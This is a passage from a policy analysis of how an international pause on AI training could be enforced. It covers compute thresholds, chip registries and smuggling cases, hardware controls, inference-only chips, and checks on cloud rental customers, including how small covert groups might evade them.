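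The cluster limit therefore protects the strict threshold fairly well. A covert group would have to run its machines undetected for five years, and would end up with a model built with five-year-old methods. The group would do better to wait or to look for more chips.

Registering clusters does almost nothing to enforce the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP. A group with 16 H100s can cross it in under three weeks and could do about twenty such runs a year, so compliance depends on people reporting their own runs. For an unregistered cluster to need a year to reach the threshold, governments would have to register everything larger than 0.8 of an H100, which means tracking single chips. They could instead raise the threshold to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about what 16 H100s can do in a year, but they would no longer monitor runs between the old threshold and the new one.

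Scher and colleagues seem to accept this weakness. They set the monitored threshold high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and they say that models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The threshold is mainly meant to help the authorities see whether methods are improving despite the ban on research. Monitored runs may use only techniques from an approved list, but a covert group could use its twenty runs a year to test unapproved ones. Barnett's finding that eight H100s were enough to develop half of the innovations he listed suggests that such tests could matter quite a lot.

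The lower threshold also makes a long covert run unlawful on about its nineteenth day, nearly five years before it would pass the strict threshold. Inspectors who find the cluster in the meantime can stop it for a violation that has already happened, without proving what the group meant to do next.

The same check gives different results for the other two proposals with hardware limits. A cluster just under the 100-H100 line in *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years at 40% of peak to reach the licensing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Aguirre's rules, a cluster just under 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in nine and a half months and the strict limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in 79 years. That looks far safer than MIRI's five years, but only because the limit is so much higher. A covert actor might build something dangerous with far less than 10²⁷ FLOP.

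All of these times assume 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. At the same 40% of peak, sixteen H100s would pass the two MIRI thresholds in about nine days and two and a half years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak. Newer chips also support 4-bit arithmetic. If developers can train well with it, the times at 40% fall to about four and a half days and fifteen months.

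The MIRI draft partly allows for this. It counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation and switching to 8-bit gives a developer no extra allowance. But the draft measures a chip's capacity as its speed multiplied by the number of bits, a product that is the same in both formats. Sixteen H100s therefore count the same in either format, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic halves the time that the hardware limit was supposed to provide.

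### Lowering the limits as methods improve

A fixed limit permits more capable models every year. To hold capability constant, governments would have to divide both the run limit and the cluster limit by g each year. The table shows the result for the MIRI figures, assuming the pause doesn't slow research at all.

| Years after the start | Strict threshold, g = 3 | Cluster limit, g = 3 | Strict threshold, g = 10 | Cluster limit, g = 10 |
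|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 | 10²³ | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 | 10²² | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | 10²¹ | 0.016 |

At g = 3, a university lab with one eight-chip server comes under the rules in the first year, and a person with two or three fast gaming computers comes under them in the third. At g = 10, the strict threshold falls in two years to the level where monitoring originally began. The rules then forbid the doctoral student's $10,000 run, and the cluster limit covers a single top-end gaming computer.

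Lowering the limit also increases the number of sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these sites probably do work other than AI training, but a government that lowered its limit from 10,000 chips to 100 would have to confirm this.

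Aguirre, who proposes a computation cap himself, cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, a cap would not be useful for very long.

Somebody also has to notice when a limit has become too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and have the power to change the limits quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computation threshold without a full vote of parliament. The panel would give new models a broad set of tests. If a new model matched an earlier one while using half the computation, the panel would have grounds to halve the limit. It would keep a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

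This works best when developers hand over their models. But during a pause, the people with the most efficient methods may be hiding them, and the panel would learn of a covert group's discovery only if somebody published it or informed on the group. The monitored runs in the MIRI draft would help less than they seem to, because the list of approved techniques excludes new methods.

Under the MIRI draft, the director-general of the treaty's technical body can immediately change the run limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of an executive council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. In the earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the council had fifteen members, who would spend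 up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then decide by majority.

The newer arrangement requires fewer people to agree, but a single refusal restores the old limit. That is the wrong default if the danger comes from acting too late. A safer rule would keep each reduction in force until both countries agreed to lift it. They might well refuse to sign such a treaty, since it would let an official they don't control restrict their companies indefinitely.

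### Whether computation still tracks capability

Critics object that total FLOP has become a poor measure of what a model can do. They can point to distillation and to GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 with far less training computation. They can also point to reasoning models, which use computation while answering that a training limit doesn't count. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned a California working group on frontier models that better algorithms and hardware could make computation thresholds obsolete.

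LawAI still supports using thresholds. It argues that most things governments regulate vary continuously, with no sudden change at the threshold, but that a threshold keeps a rule narrow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats the threshold as a first filter. Models that exceed it get closer scrutiny, and regulators update the figure as technology changes.

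The filter argument is weaker for a pause than for ordinary regulation. If a filter catches a harmless model, a closer review can correct the mistake, and the MIRI draft lets its technical body make exceptions. But nobody reviews runs below the lowest threshold, so the filter would miss a small group that found a way to build something dangerous with 10²¹ FLOP.

A better reply is that the computation in a training run can be estimated in advance from the chips and the time available. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. By then the dangerous model exists, and a covert actor won't submit it for testing. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

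A compute limit works by restricting what one group can do with the methods it has. The objection also confuses this with using FLOP to rank models from different developers and years, which works badly because their methods differ so much. Within each of Meta's Llama families, more computation produced a more capable model. A covert group with 16 H100s and the best published methods would build a better model with 1,000, so keeping it to 16 limits its model even when nobody can say exactly how capable that model will be.

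## Controlling who can buy training chips

A limit of 16 H100s has little effect unless someone controls who can get more than that. This control is easiest at the factory, where a regulator deals with only a few firms, and it gets harder each time a chip changes owners.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips is AMD. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei also design chips, but largely for their own services and customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A small group can rarely buy these chips, so it is essentially limited to Nvidia, AMD and their resellers.

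TSMC prints the designs onto silicon wafers with ASML's machines. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single process, which probably only two or three plants support, according to Scher and colleagues. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures governments could take at this stage, including restricting the sale of machines and wafers, watching for new plants, and sending inspectors to check that a plant makes only authorized designs or stays within a quota. Governments could also confirm that a plant they closed had shut down by checking satellite images and its electricity use.

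Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on one base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or quality.

These steps give inspectors several independent counts. For example, an H100 has five working stacks of memory, so dividing the number of stacks delivered by five should give the number of chips that leave the packaging plant. But a plant that packages a million chips a year and can account for 99.9% of them has lost track of 1,000. Comparing totals can reveal a large diversion, so inspectors need an identity number for every chip only if they want to find losses as small as 16 chips.

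| Step | Firms | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | One (ASML) | License each machine and inspect the plant that uses it |
| Fabrication | One for nearly all advanced chips (TSMC) | Count wafers and check designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Allow sales only to registered chip makers and compare deliveries with output |
| Advanced packaging | One at large scale (TSMC) | Give each chip an identity number |
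| First sale | Two main chip sellers, then many server makers and distributors | License both seller and buyer |
| Resale | Any owner | Approve each transfer |
| Disposal | Many recyclers and repair shops | Destroy the chip in front of a witness |

China is the main exception to this concentration. Its largest chip maker, SMIC, can produce AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, though PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts it about three years behind and says that many of its chips are defective. A private group would first have to develop cutting-edge optics and lasers to make its own lithography machines, according to *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal for setting limits by breakout time. Small actors must therefore get chips made by someone else.

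Controls on memory and packaging don't cover gaming cards, which use ordinary memory and simpler packaging. These cards are slower than specialized training chips, but people can train models on them. A regime could count them at the fabrication plant, but it would then have to decide whether to track millions of cards, nearly all of which go into home computers.

### A registry with licensed transfers

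A chip registry would track each chip and its owners from the packaging plant until the chip is destroyed. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru reports in *Ученые предложили создать экстренный выключатель для искусственного интеллекта* that researchers proposed a global registry in early 2024, with a unique identifier for each chip that would remain in use after export. No government appears to run such a registry yet, so the details still have to be designed.

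The packaging plant would open an entry for each chip before it left the building. The entry would give the chip's identity number, model and capacity in H100-equivalents, and later its owner and address. An owner who wanted to sell a chip would apply for a transfer license. The national authority would check the buyer's identity and add up the chips already held by the buyer, its affiliates and anyone else at the same address. If the authority approved the sale, the seller would remain liable for the chip until the buyer confirmed receipt. International inspectors could audit the national authority by picking entries at random and asking to see the chips.

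Under the MIRI limit, a buyer of eight H100s could keep them in an office without further monitoring. The registry would still have to record the sale, because later orders could take the buyer over the limit. A buyer of eight B200s would need a monitored facility from the first order.

A buyer of 80,000 H100s would spend about $2.5 billion at the price MIRI uses and would have to name a monitored data center before delivery. Inspectors could then check all the chips in one building. If the same chips were sold to separate buyers in lots of eight, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 buyers. Small purchases would therefore cost more per chip to inspect, and the authority would probably have to rely on remote checks and occasional visits for them.

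### What smuggling shows about private buyers

US export controls provide the best evidence of how private buyers get around a licensing system. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since October 2022. The rules cover the sale but include no check on where the chips end up, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes a technical remedy.

In August 2025, according to *5G CATS*, Los Angeles prosecutors accused two Chinese nationals of illegally sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. In November 2025, Florida prosecutors charged four people with illegally sending 400 A100s, the model before the H100, to China. A Tampa company that called itself a realtor but wasn't one allegedly bought the chips. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of which contained 50 of the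 newer H200s.

The most recent of the three cases is the largest by value. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the final user. The servers contained A100s, H100s and two models of gaming card. *5G CATS* notes that in both California cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had left.

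That would be too late for a pause. The 400 A100s in the Florida case are equivalent to about 126 H100s, nearly eight times the MIRI limit. At 40% of their peak speed, they would pass the strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months. The exports alleged in the Los Angeles case lasted 33 months, long enough for a customer to finish several such runs before anyone made an arrest.

Estimates of the total are rough. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *5G CATS* cites a report that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At MIRI's price, that would buy about 32,000 H100s, or roughly 130,000 a year at that rate. This is close to CNAS's central estimate,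 but smugglers charge more than the normal price, so the $1 billion may represent fewer chips.

It is unclear how much of this would apply during a pause. The smugglers were supplying a large market in a country whose government had no reason to stop them. If China joined the pause, that market would shrink and Chinese police would be looking for the same chips. But a small actor would need only a small fraction of the number already smuggled.

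Senator Tom Cotton introduced a partial remedy, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. It would require export-controlled chips to have a means of verifying their location, and exporters to report chips that had been diverted. In November 2026, *5G CATS* still described American controls as covering only sales. Even if the bill became law, it would not cover chips sold within the United States, where an American covert actor would most likely buy them.

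### Controls built into the chip

Engineers could also build some controls into the hardware, so a regime would depend less on paperwork. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies 20 such mechanisms and notes that policy proposals rely on them although hardly anyone has studied their engineering. Earlier, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) described chips with tamper-resistant parts that would enforce rules agreed between countries, including limits on the size of training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on an August 2024 workshop, discusses possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism.

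**Location verification** uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip had not gone to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, if the reply arrived in less than 25 milliseconds.

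The method needs a key that an attacker can't copy. Nvidia introduced suitable security features with the H100, so the A100 and the gaming cards in the Earthmade case lack them. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software that would work first on its Blackwell chips, which include the B200. The technique is therefore close to practical use for newer chips. But an owner can decline the software or disconnect the chip from the internet, so a regime would have to treat a missing reply as grounds for a visit.

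The main weakness of location checks against small actors is their imprecision. An error of one millisecond corresponds to 150 kilometers, so the server's measurements can't show whether three eight-chip machines are in three cities or in one basement. *5G CATS* proposes authorizing chips over 5G mobile networks. A mobile cell covers a far smaller area, so this might locate a chip more precisely, but the proposal is only weeks old. No location check can show what a chip is computing, so a covert group that trained models at its chips' registered address would pass.

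**Offline licensing** makes a chip stop working unless its owner keeps renewing permission. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, reported a version from CNAS in which a government or international regulator would issue the licenses and could cut off training by refusing to renew them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which small security circuits on the chip each generate a random 128-bit number. The owner sends the numbers to the regulator, who signs a license for each. The circuit checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the silicon, and lets its part of the chip keep running if the signature is valid.

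The design assumes about a thousand of these circuits on every chip, each needing two licenses a day. An owner can't reuse an old license, because a new random number has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one. An attacker who disabled one circuit would still have to disable the rest. Stolen chips would therefore stop working within about a day, whether the thief had taken one or ten thousand.

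This would be the best of the built-in controls against small actors, but also the least ready. The design requires new silicon, so nobody can add it to chips already in use. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The objection is serious because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key or blocked the renewals could control or disable a large part of the world's AI hardware.

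**Limits on interconnection** slow the links between machines so that they can still run models but can't easily train large ones together. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones limited to perhaps 100 megabytes per second. A stricter version would put a device on each cable to verify that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes per second. Running a model needs even less, because the input and output are text. By the essay's figures, Google handled 480 trillion tokens a month and had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, with around 100 to a rack. If Google spread the work evenly, each rack would handle about 6,000 tokens, or 25 kilobytes, per second.

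Machines training a model together must exchange large amounts of data. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the corrections they exchange at each step take up about 200 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. Sending them takes half a second at 400 gigabytes per second, 33 minutes at 100 megabytes per second and 23 days at 100 kilobytes per second. At 33 minutes a step, communication alone would take more than six years in a run of 100,000 steps, unless the developer used methods that exchange corrections less often.

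Connecting racks with slow cables works with existing chips and doesn't require Nvidia's cooperation. *Article VII* of the earlier MIRI treaty draft lets inspectors impose such limits, and requires owners to switch chips off if inspectors can't otherwise be sure the chips aren't being used for training. But this control only works for large data centers, because slow cables don't affect the links inside a rack, and one rack holds around 100 H100-equivalents, six times the MIRI limit.

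### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, 26 researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause on AI training. The authors include the statistician William Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all at the University of California, Berkeley. Manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available, except perhaps in a few internationally supervised research centers.

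The plan assumes that both the United States and China want to pause but don't trust each other. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause would last "maybe 10 years". The three Berkeley authors write in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Halting chip production addresses a problem that a ban on training alone would leave. If companies keep buying chips to run models, a violator who diverts a fixed share of them has more computing power each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a US–Chinese pause of this kind and finds that a secret program reaches the frozen frontier sooner as the world's stock of chips grows. If monitoring costs half the assumed amount, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides through month 31.8, a little over half of the five-year pause. If it costs twice the assumed amount, cooperation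 isn't worthwhile even at the start.

Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue under monitoring and would ban it only if monitoring or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The hardwired plan falls between those options because factories can keep operating and people can keep using AI, but the number of training chips can only fall.

#### Whether inference-only chips can exist

Inference reads a model's parameters, while ordinary training also works backward through the model and rewrites them. A chip designer can leave out or restrict the operations that training needs, and Holliday adds that the chips could be limited to running models that had passed a safety standard. The second restriction matters because a chip that accepted any parameters could still do some training. Researchers have fine-tuned language models, slowly, by changing the parameters at random and using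 inference to measure the effect.

Chips that merely favor inference are not enough to prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says people could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort, and cites someone who had done so with Amazon's Inferentia. The paper rates credible inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away.

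The strictest design permanently etches one model's parameters into the chip. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article, describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas. The HC1 contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but no independent tests had appeared when the article came out. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 of these chips.

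Such chips have sold poorly so far because companies replace their models so often. The Mint article points out that a pause would remove that drawback. Smuggling would also be easier to spot if most permitted chips needed no high-bandwidth memory, since an unexplained order for that memory would be suspicious.

Even etched chips could help small actors adapt or train models. The HC1 has rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behavior. A group could train an adapter on a few old chips and run it on many new ones. It could also run a strong approved model on inference-only chips to produce text for distilling it into a smaller model.

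#### The existing stock and the ten-year estimate

In the years before inference-only chips are plentiful, governments would have to register the old chips and check what they are being used for. Fithian argues that AI chips leave long paper trails. A company that spends $10 million on computers reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. He is a co-author of the paper and runs a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

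The tax argument is much weaker for a covert actor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so at the US federal corporate rate of 21% the deduction would be worth at most $105,000. A group that wanted to hide its chips could give that up. The missing 0.1% could also be a large number of chips. One-thousandth of Google's holdings in late 2025 would be about 3,000 H100-equivalents, and a group with all of them in one place could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days. The missing chips would more likely be scattered among many owners, but 0.1% of the world's stock would also be much more than 3,000 H100-equivalents.

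The authors are mainly worried about violations on a far larger scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A violator trying to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that they were doing something else. This argument is strong when applied to states and large developers, but the Mint article concedes that someone training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

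The ten-year estimate depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If the computation needed to match Astra falls by a factor of g each year, the number of chips needed to do it in the same time falls by a factor of g¹⁰ over the decade. Starting from 100,000 chips, about 1,700 would be enough after ten years at g = 1.5, about 100 at g = 2, and only two at g = 3. Most published estimates of g are 3 or higher. Old chips would also wear out, but at g = 3, two-thirds of a hidden stock would have to fail every year to offset algorithmic progress. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible for a rival superpower trying to get far ahead of Astra, but for a small group trying to match it, the estimate holds only if research slows a great deal.

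The authors write in Mint that the plan may fail without a complete enough census of old chips, that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience. They also expect cheating to become easier to hide as training grows more efficient. The companies that own today's best models could become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them. Fithian says the tools for verifying that old chips aren't being used for training are still being developed, and Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

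### Orders of eight chips

Stopping production is the only factory control that affects a buyer of eight chips as much as a buyer of 80,000, because neither can buy a new one. While production continues, controls on machines, wafers and memory limit how many chips exist but have little effect on who gets a particular server. *AI breakout time* compares tracing a $400 million transaction with tracing a $40,000 one, which is closer to the cost of a few chips.

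Koopmanschap and Barten agree that chips are easier to divert, for example in transit, when a violator needs fewer of them, but they think tracking does not fundamentally break down at any particular cluster size. That seems right for a registry, though its chance of catching a violator falls quickly as the number of diverted chips gets smaller.

Suppose a covert group recruits people who each legally buy eight H100s and hand them over. Suppose also that inspectors visit a random 5% of small owners each year and always notice missing chips. To collect 1,000 chips, the group needs 125 buyers, and the chance that inspectors visit none of them in a year is 0.95¹²⁵, or about 0.2%. To collect 32 chips, twice the MIRI limit, it needs only four buyers, and the chance that inspectors visit none of them is 81%. Inspecting half of all small owners each year would reduce that chance to about 6%, at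 ten times the cost.

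## Checking who rents computing power

A covert group that can rent chips doesn't need to recruit people to buy them or find a building to house them. The provider has already bought the machines, housed them and joined them with fast links, and it charges by the hour. The group owns no machines that an inspector could later find.

Renting also costs much less than buying. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed takes about 702,000 hours to do 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in the MIRI draft. The table shows the calculated cost of that run and others at an assumed price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Each extra dollar per hour would add about $700,000 to the cost of the 10²⁴ FLOP run.

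| Training run | H100-hours | Rent at $2 to $3 an hour | H100s to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitored threshold) | 7,000 | $14,000 to $21,000 | 4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (strict threshold) | 702,000 | $1.4 million to $2.1 million | 325 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | $14 million to $21 million | 3,250 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 351 million | $700 million to $1.05 billion | 162,500 |

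Buying 325 H100s would cost about $10 million at MIRI's price. Renting them would cost between a seventh and a fifth as much, so even a rich individual could afford it.

Companies that can't buy chips already rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, because data centers there could rent computing time to Chinese firms. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that one customer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found the customer. If each chip is as fast as a B200, which is 2.3 times as fast as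 an H100, together they could do 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days.

### What the provider would do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies that rent out computing power could check their customers on a regulator's behalf, much as banks do. The procedure has five steps when adapted to a pause.

The provider first runs *know-your-customer checks* to establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns or controls it, and what it wants the chips for. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, but customers can fake much of this. For customers who want a lot of computing power, Heim and colleagues suggest the stricter checks that banks run on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

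Next, the provider sets a reporting level and compares each customer's use with it. To estimate use, it multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the hours of rental and an assumed rate of utilization. These figures come from billing records, which customers can hardly alter. The result is roughly the most computation that any single training run could have used. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at fixed fractions of the legal limit, according to Ansari. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a warning at one-tenth of it, a customer using 325 H100s would trigger the warning on the ninth day. The provider shouldn't assume too low a utilization, because a skilled group that achieved 60% would reach the limit in about 468,000 chip-hours.

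The third step is to look for signs of large-scale training without reading the customer's code or data. Training keeps many chips busy at a nearly constant rate, makes them exchange data in regular patterns, and involves little internet traffic. In research, programs that sort workloads by these signs have reached 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly generated the test data themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a real data center.

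A customer may also disguise its training. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested these programs against deliberate evasion, but several papers have since done so. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a facility's power use and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises it tested was effective, and over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, that disguise raised the computation needed for an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the same held for a 10²⁴ run, the rent would rise to between $2.7 million and $7.7 million, and the provider's meter would record the extra chip-hours.

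*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also reports detecting nearly all undisguised training, using a threshold at which no genuine inference was classified as training. These results are encouraging for a facility with one operator. But in a shared data center with 100,000 chips, the power used by one customer's 325 chips would probably be too small to pick out from the total, so the provider would need separate meters on smaller groups of machines.

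If the readings contradict the customer's declaration, the provider asks for an explanation. It reports the customer to the regulator when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Finally, the provider can slow or restrict the work, or close the account. Cloud companies already do this. During a pause they would have to act before the customer's total computing use reached the limit. They would also need to freeze the saved parameters, since the customer could otherwise resume training elsewhere.

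Heim and colleagues designed this for the largest customers. Their example is a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, and they expect few customers to need that much. Many more can rent 325 chips, and even more can rent the four needed to cross the monitored threshold in the same time. Intelligence reports on all of these customers would be too expensive, so a pause would have to rely more on metering and simpler identity checks.

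Few proposals for a pause discuss the rental of computing power. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues, would have computing providers check their customers. Among these eight, only the MIRI draft would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement, but its inspectors would still need the provider's records to find out who is using which chips in a shared data center.

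### Adding up use across accounts

A limit on each account would be easy to avoid. A developer could spread the 325 chips over 21 accounts, with no more than 16 H100s each. Over 90 days, each account would use about 35,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what the run needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that one actor may be coordinating all of a provider's customers and dividing the work into stages or among accounts running at the same time.

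Dividing a training run among several providers at the same time is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data. It is easier to use the providers one after another. If a group used 325 chips at each of six providers in turn, each provider would see only 15 days of use, a sixth of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the amount, since the rate would be suspicious from the first day.

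Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together those they know one person has made in a day. Splitting a payment to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime in itself, even if the money was legally earned and the customer uses several banks. A pause regime could likewise make it an offense to split a training run to avoid a report. Prosecutors could then act without having to prove that the group had trained a forbidden model.

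To add up use across companies, a central office must receive reports from all of them, and the reporting level must be low enough to include each account's share. At a level of 7,000 H100-hours, which corresponds to the monitored threshold, each of the 21 accounts would appear in the office's records after about 18 days. To avoid being reported, the group would need about 100 accounts that appeared to belong to unrelated customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that authorities can detect this kind of splitting, provided each company can recognize training on its own machines.

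The office would still have to work out which accounts the same group controls. A group can register accounts through front companies or pay other people to open them, so the names won't match. Payment details and device identifiers may reveal the connection. Network traffic may too, since two sets of machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same task, even if different customers pay for them.

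### The legal position in December 2026

Since 2021, the United States has considered requiring cloud companies to check their customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The Commerce Department published a proposed rule in January 2024, modeled on banks' identity checks. American providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider that deliberately avoided finding out would still have this duty, because the definition of knowledge includes willful blindness.

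The i2Coalition, an industry group, objected in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its models. That would be easy for lawful customers, but a covert actor could lie. The rule is still a proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Even if the Commerce Department adopted it, the checks would cover only foreign customers, so an American group could rent from an American provider without being checked. Heim and colleagues recommend covering domestic customers too.

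A narrower rule has been in force since November 19, 2026, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict remote access to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license to send such chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. That threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. With that many, a group could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. The rule also does not cover groups based anywhere else, so it would do little to enforce a pause against small actors.

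Some of its details would be worth copying, though. It adds up computing across data centers that share their work, covers access through an intermediary, and applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

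The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the new restrictions, and notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law granting it that authority.

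That law is the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow the bureau to license remote access to controlled chips and penalize violations. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was still a bill in early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Like the rule, it targets foreign adversaries.

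European and Chinese law cover parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't place that duty on the companies renting out the chips. The EU also collects energy data from data centers of 500 kilowatts or more, enough power for roughly 500 H100s. This helps regulators locate data centers but doesn't identify their customers. China has long required real-name registration for many online services, which would help verify customers' identities but doesn't by itself total each customer's computing use.

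### Ways around the checks

Small resellers can hide the real user from the original provider. They rent computing power in bulk and sell it in smaller amounts, so the provider sees one large, lawful customer. The provider could require resellers to make the same checks and pass on their totals, but a reseller with five employees has little capacity to investigate customers and loses money by turning them away. The regulator would probably have to license resellers and audit them by posing as suspicious customers.

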